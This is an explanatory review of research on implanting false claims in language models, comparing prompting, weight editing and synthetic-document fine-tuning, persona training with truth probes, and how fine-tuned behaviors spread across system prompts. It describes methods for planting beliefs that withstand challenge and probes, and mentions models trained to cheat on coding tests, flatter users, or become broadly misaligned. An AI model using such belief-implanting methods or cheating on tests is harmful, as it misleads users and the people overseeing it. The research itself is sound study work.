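Slocum and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 claims, one at a time, by three methods:

- Prompting, with the most effective of 20 system prompts that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible.
- Knowledge editing with AlphaEdit, which calculates a change to one layer's weights that links a subject to a new answer.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on many generated documents that treat the claim as true.

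In the third method, a language model writes a detailed account of a world in which the claim holds. It then comes up with types of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, and writes and revises examples of each. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

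| Check | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use in related work | Good | Poor | Good |
| Survival under challenge | Poor | Poor | Good, except for some of the least plausible claims |
| Ordinary truth probe | Good, except for the least plausible claims | Poor | Good, except for the least plausible claims |

Prompting thus passed two of the three checks. In Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning also had almost no effect on the claims implanted with synthetic documents, and the model changed sides partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

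Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter probe on Llama 3.1 8B, after implanting 20 false claims and 20 true ones. To find any single direction that separated true from false, they trained the probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the one left out. It classified most of the implanted false claims as false, but missed three of the five about events before the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its pretraining data end) and all of those about later events. However, at least one of the later events on the paper's list, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened, so classifying that claim as true is not an error.

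The comparison does not control for the amount of text, since a system prompt contains far less than 40,000 documents. The challenge test also favors training, because a prompted model still has the correct temperature in its weights, and it is sensible for it to return to that value when told to distrust what it was taught. Returning to earlier knowledge would be a fault if the prompt contained a correct new price list, so repeating the test with true claims that the model has never seen would be useful.

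### Claims that resist

The hardest claims to implant were those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the inverse cube law and the idea that π varies from place to place. Subtler falsehoods were easier to implant, such as the claim that children dream in black and white until they are three or four. False accounts of recent events were also easier, such as one in which a golfer turned down an offer he had in fact accepted.

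A developer can partly predict the outcome from the probability that the original model gives to the false option in multiple-choice questions, which explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Plausible claims also needed less text. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though more documents kept strengthening belief in the least plausible claims.

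Paraphrases of a single account worked as well as varied documents when the model was asked direct questions, but much worse on related tasks. A developer who asks only direct questions would miss the difference.

Even varied documents may not change what a model does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The model expressed different sentiment when asked directly, but its behavior on downstream tasks did not change. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a downstream task. The document results differ from Slocum and colleagues', possibly because an oven program needs a temperature, whereas a fact about factory farming affects a task only if the model also cares about it.

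### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues tested 15 personas on Llama 3.3 70B, ten of them historical figures such as Charles Darwin and five types of person such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected false statements the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, and false statements on similar topics the person would have rejected.

They first checked that the model took on the character. A judge model assessed whether its answers to questions about details such as name and birthplace fitted the person, and rated from 0 to 100 how far its answers to open questions were in character.

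| Method | Identity adopted | Worldview score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt describing the person | 100% | 59.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 98.4% | 86.8 |
| No facts in the prompt | 0% | 5.3 |
| 4 biographical facts | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 6 facts | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 10 facts | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 15 facts | 37.3% | 25.5 |
| 20 facts | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 facts | 50.4% | 30.4 |

The facts never named the person. The averages combine very different rates, since the model adopted the personas of some famous people 80% to 100% of the time and never adopted those of some obscure people. This variation may explain why ten facts have less effect here than in Berczi and colleagues' experiment with Hitler.

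The depth tests gave different results. The experimenters put a false claim in the model's earlier answer, then either objected that many experts disagree or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. They compared persona fine-tuning with two other kinds of training. One, Open Character Training, teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then fine-tunes it on self-descriptions in character. The other was training on bad medical advice, which had made a model broadly misaligned. The main test claims for that model denied or praised historical atrocities.

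| Training | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim | Probe shift toward "true" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The persona model often withdrew a claim while still speaking as Darwin. It defended true statements from the person's era 65% of the time, so it did not give in to every objection. Models given the persona only through a prompt defended the false claims even less often than the fine-tuned models did.

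The amount of training does not explain the gap between the first and last rows. Sturgeon and colleagues trained one Llama model on Ada Lovelace's answers and another on bad medical advice, using 7,049 examples for each. The Lovelace model defended 3% of its claims, while the medical advice model defended 46%.

The last column is less reliable than the others because its 0.28 averages only the two categories of claim, out of 13, that changed most. The average over all 13 is about 0.11. It is still striking that medical advice changed how a model represents the Holocaust. The misaligned model also defended ordinary factual errors at high rates, although the probe's readings hardly changed on them. Defending claims under challenge is therefore partly a general habit of the model, and weak evidence that it believes any particular claim.

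Unlike the other two figures, the 0.12 for Open Character Training subtracts the change in falsehoods the person would have rejected. It also comes from layer 30, where the probe could not distinguish true from false in chat format. At layer 56, the same measure is 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original direction but a new scale. All three are positive, so some change probably occurred, but the estimate of its size depends on the probe.

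Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts left the model's representation of truth nearly unchanged, whereas Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probe scored prompted claims as true. The content of the prompts may explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues' prompts contained arguments for a specific claim, while Sturgeon and colleagues' persona prompts described a person without stating the false beliefs.

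### The system prompt used in training

Developers often fine-tune with the same system prompt before every example, and the behavior may then appear only with that prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured how far it spreads:

narrowness = rate with the training prompt − average rate with other prompts

They trained 120 models, using two base models, 15 system prompts and four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", did so in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with other prompts. The difference, or narrowness, was 9.6 points. Other training prompts confined the behavior much more to the prompt used in training.

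They propose that every context shares a default persona, roughly the helpful assistant that appears when there is no system prompt. On this account, training in a context close to the default changes the shared persona, so its effects spread widely, while training under an unusual character has more local effects. To test this, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activity from the default before any fine-tuning. Training generalized more narrowly under prompts that moved it farther, with an average correlation between distance and narrowness of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama. Distance is better for ranking prompts by narrowness than for predicting how far a given behavior will spread.

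Interventions support the account. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer web texts under a playful-mentor prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it to cheat on coding tests under that prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. They could also confine a behavior by adding a KL penalty for any change in the model's answers under the default prompt. With the penalty, the goblin model mentioned goblins in 64.0% of answers under its training prompt and 6.1% under others. Because the penalty covered only the default prompt, the drop under other prompts suggests that those prompts share something with the default.

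Slocum and colleagues saw a similar effect with beliefs. Labeling every training document as false hardly weakened the model's belief in the implanted claims, apart from the least plausible ones. But when they trained the model on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend the claim was true, it no longer held the claim once they removed the prompt.

### Whether training always goes deeper

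Training does not always instill beliefs more deeply than prompting does. Training on synthetic documents did so for plausible claims, since it was the only method whose results held up well under challenge. AlphaEdit, which changes the weights directly, did worse than a good prompt. Persona fine-tuning made the model's answers more in character than a system prompt did, but left the model's representation of truth almost unchanged.

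Text in the prompt can also weaken beliefs a model learned in training. When a model trained on synthetic documents received a web search result with the true account, its belief in the false claim fell substantially. A search result supporting the falsehood swayed the original model about as easily, so the drop reflects trust in the search result more than a return to the original belief. A company that fine-tunes a model on new facts should therefore expect an outdated web page to sometimes override them.

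The content and context of the training text seem to matter more than whether the weights change. Synthetic documents assert a claim thousands of times as a fact about the world. The persona examples were answers to everyday questions, such as whether people can truly change, and came with a system prompt that told the model to be Darwin. If Zhao and colleagues are right, such a prompt would limit much of the change to the role. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning one model on the answers with the persona prompt and another on the same answers without it, then running all three checks on both models with no system prompt.
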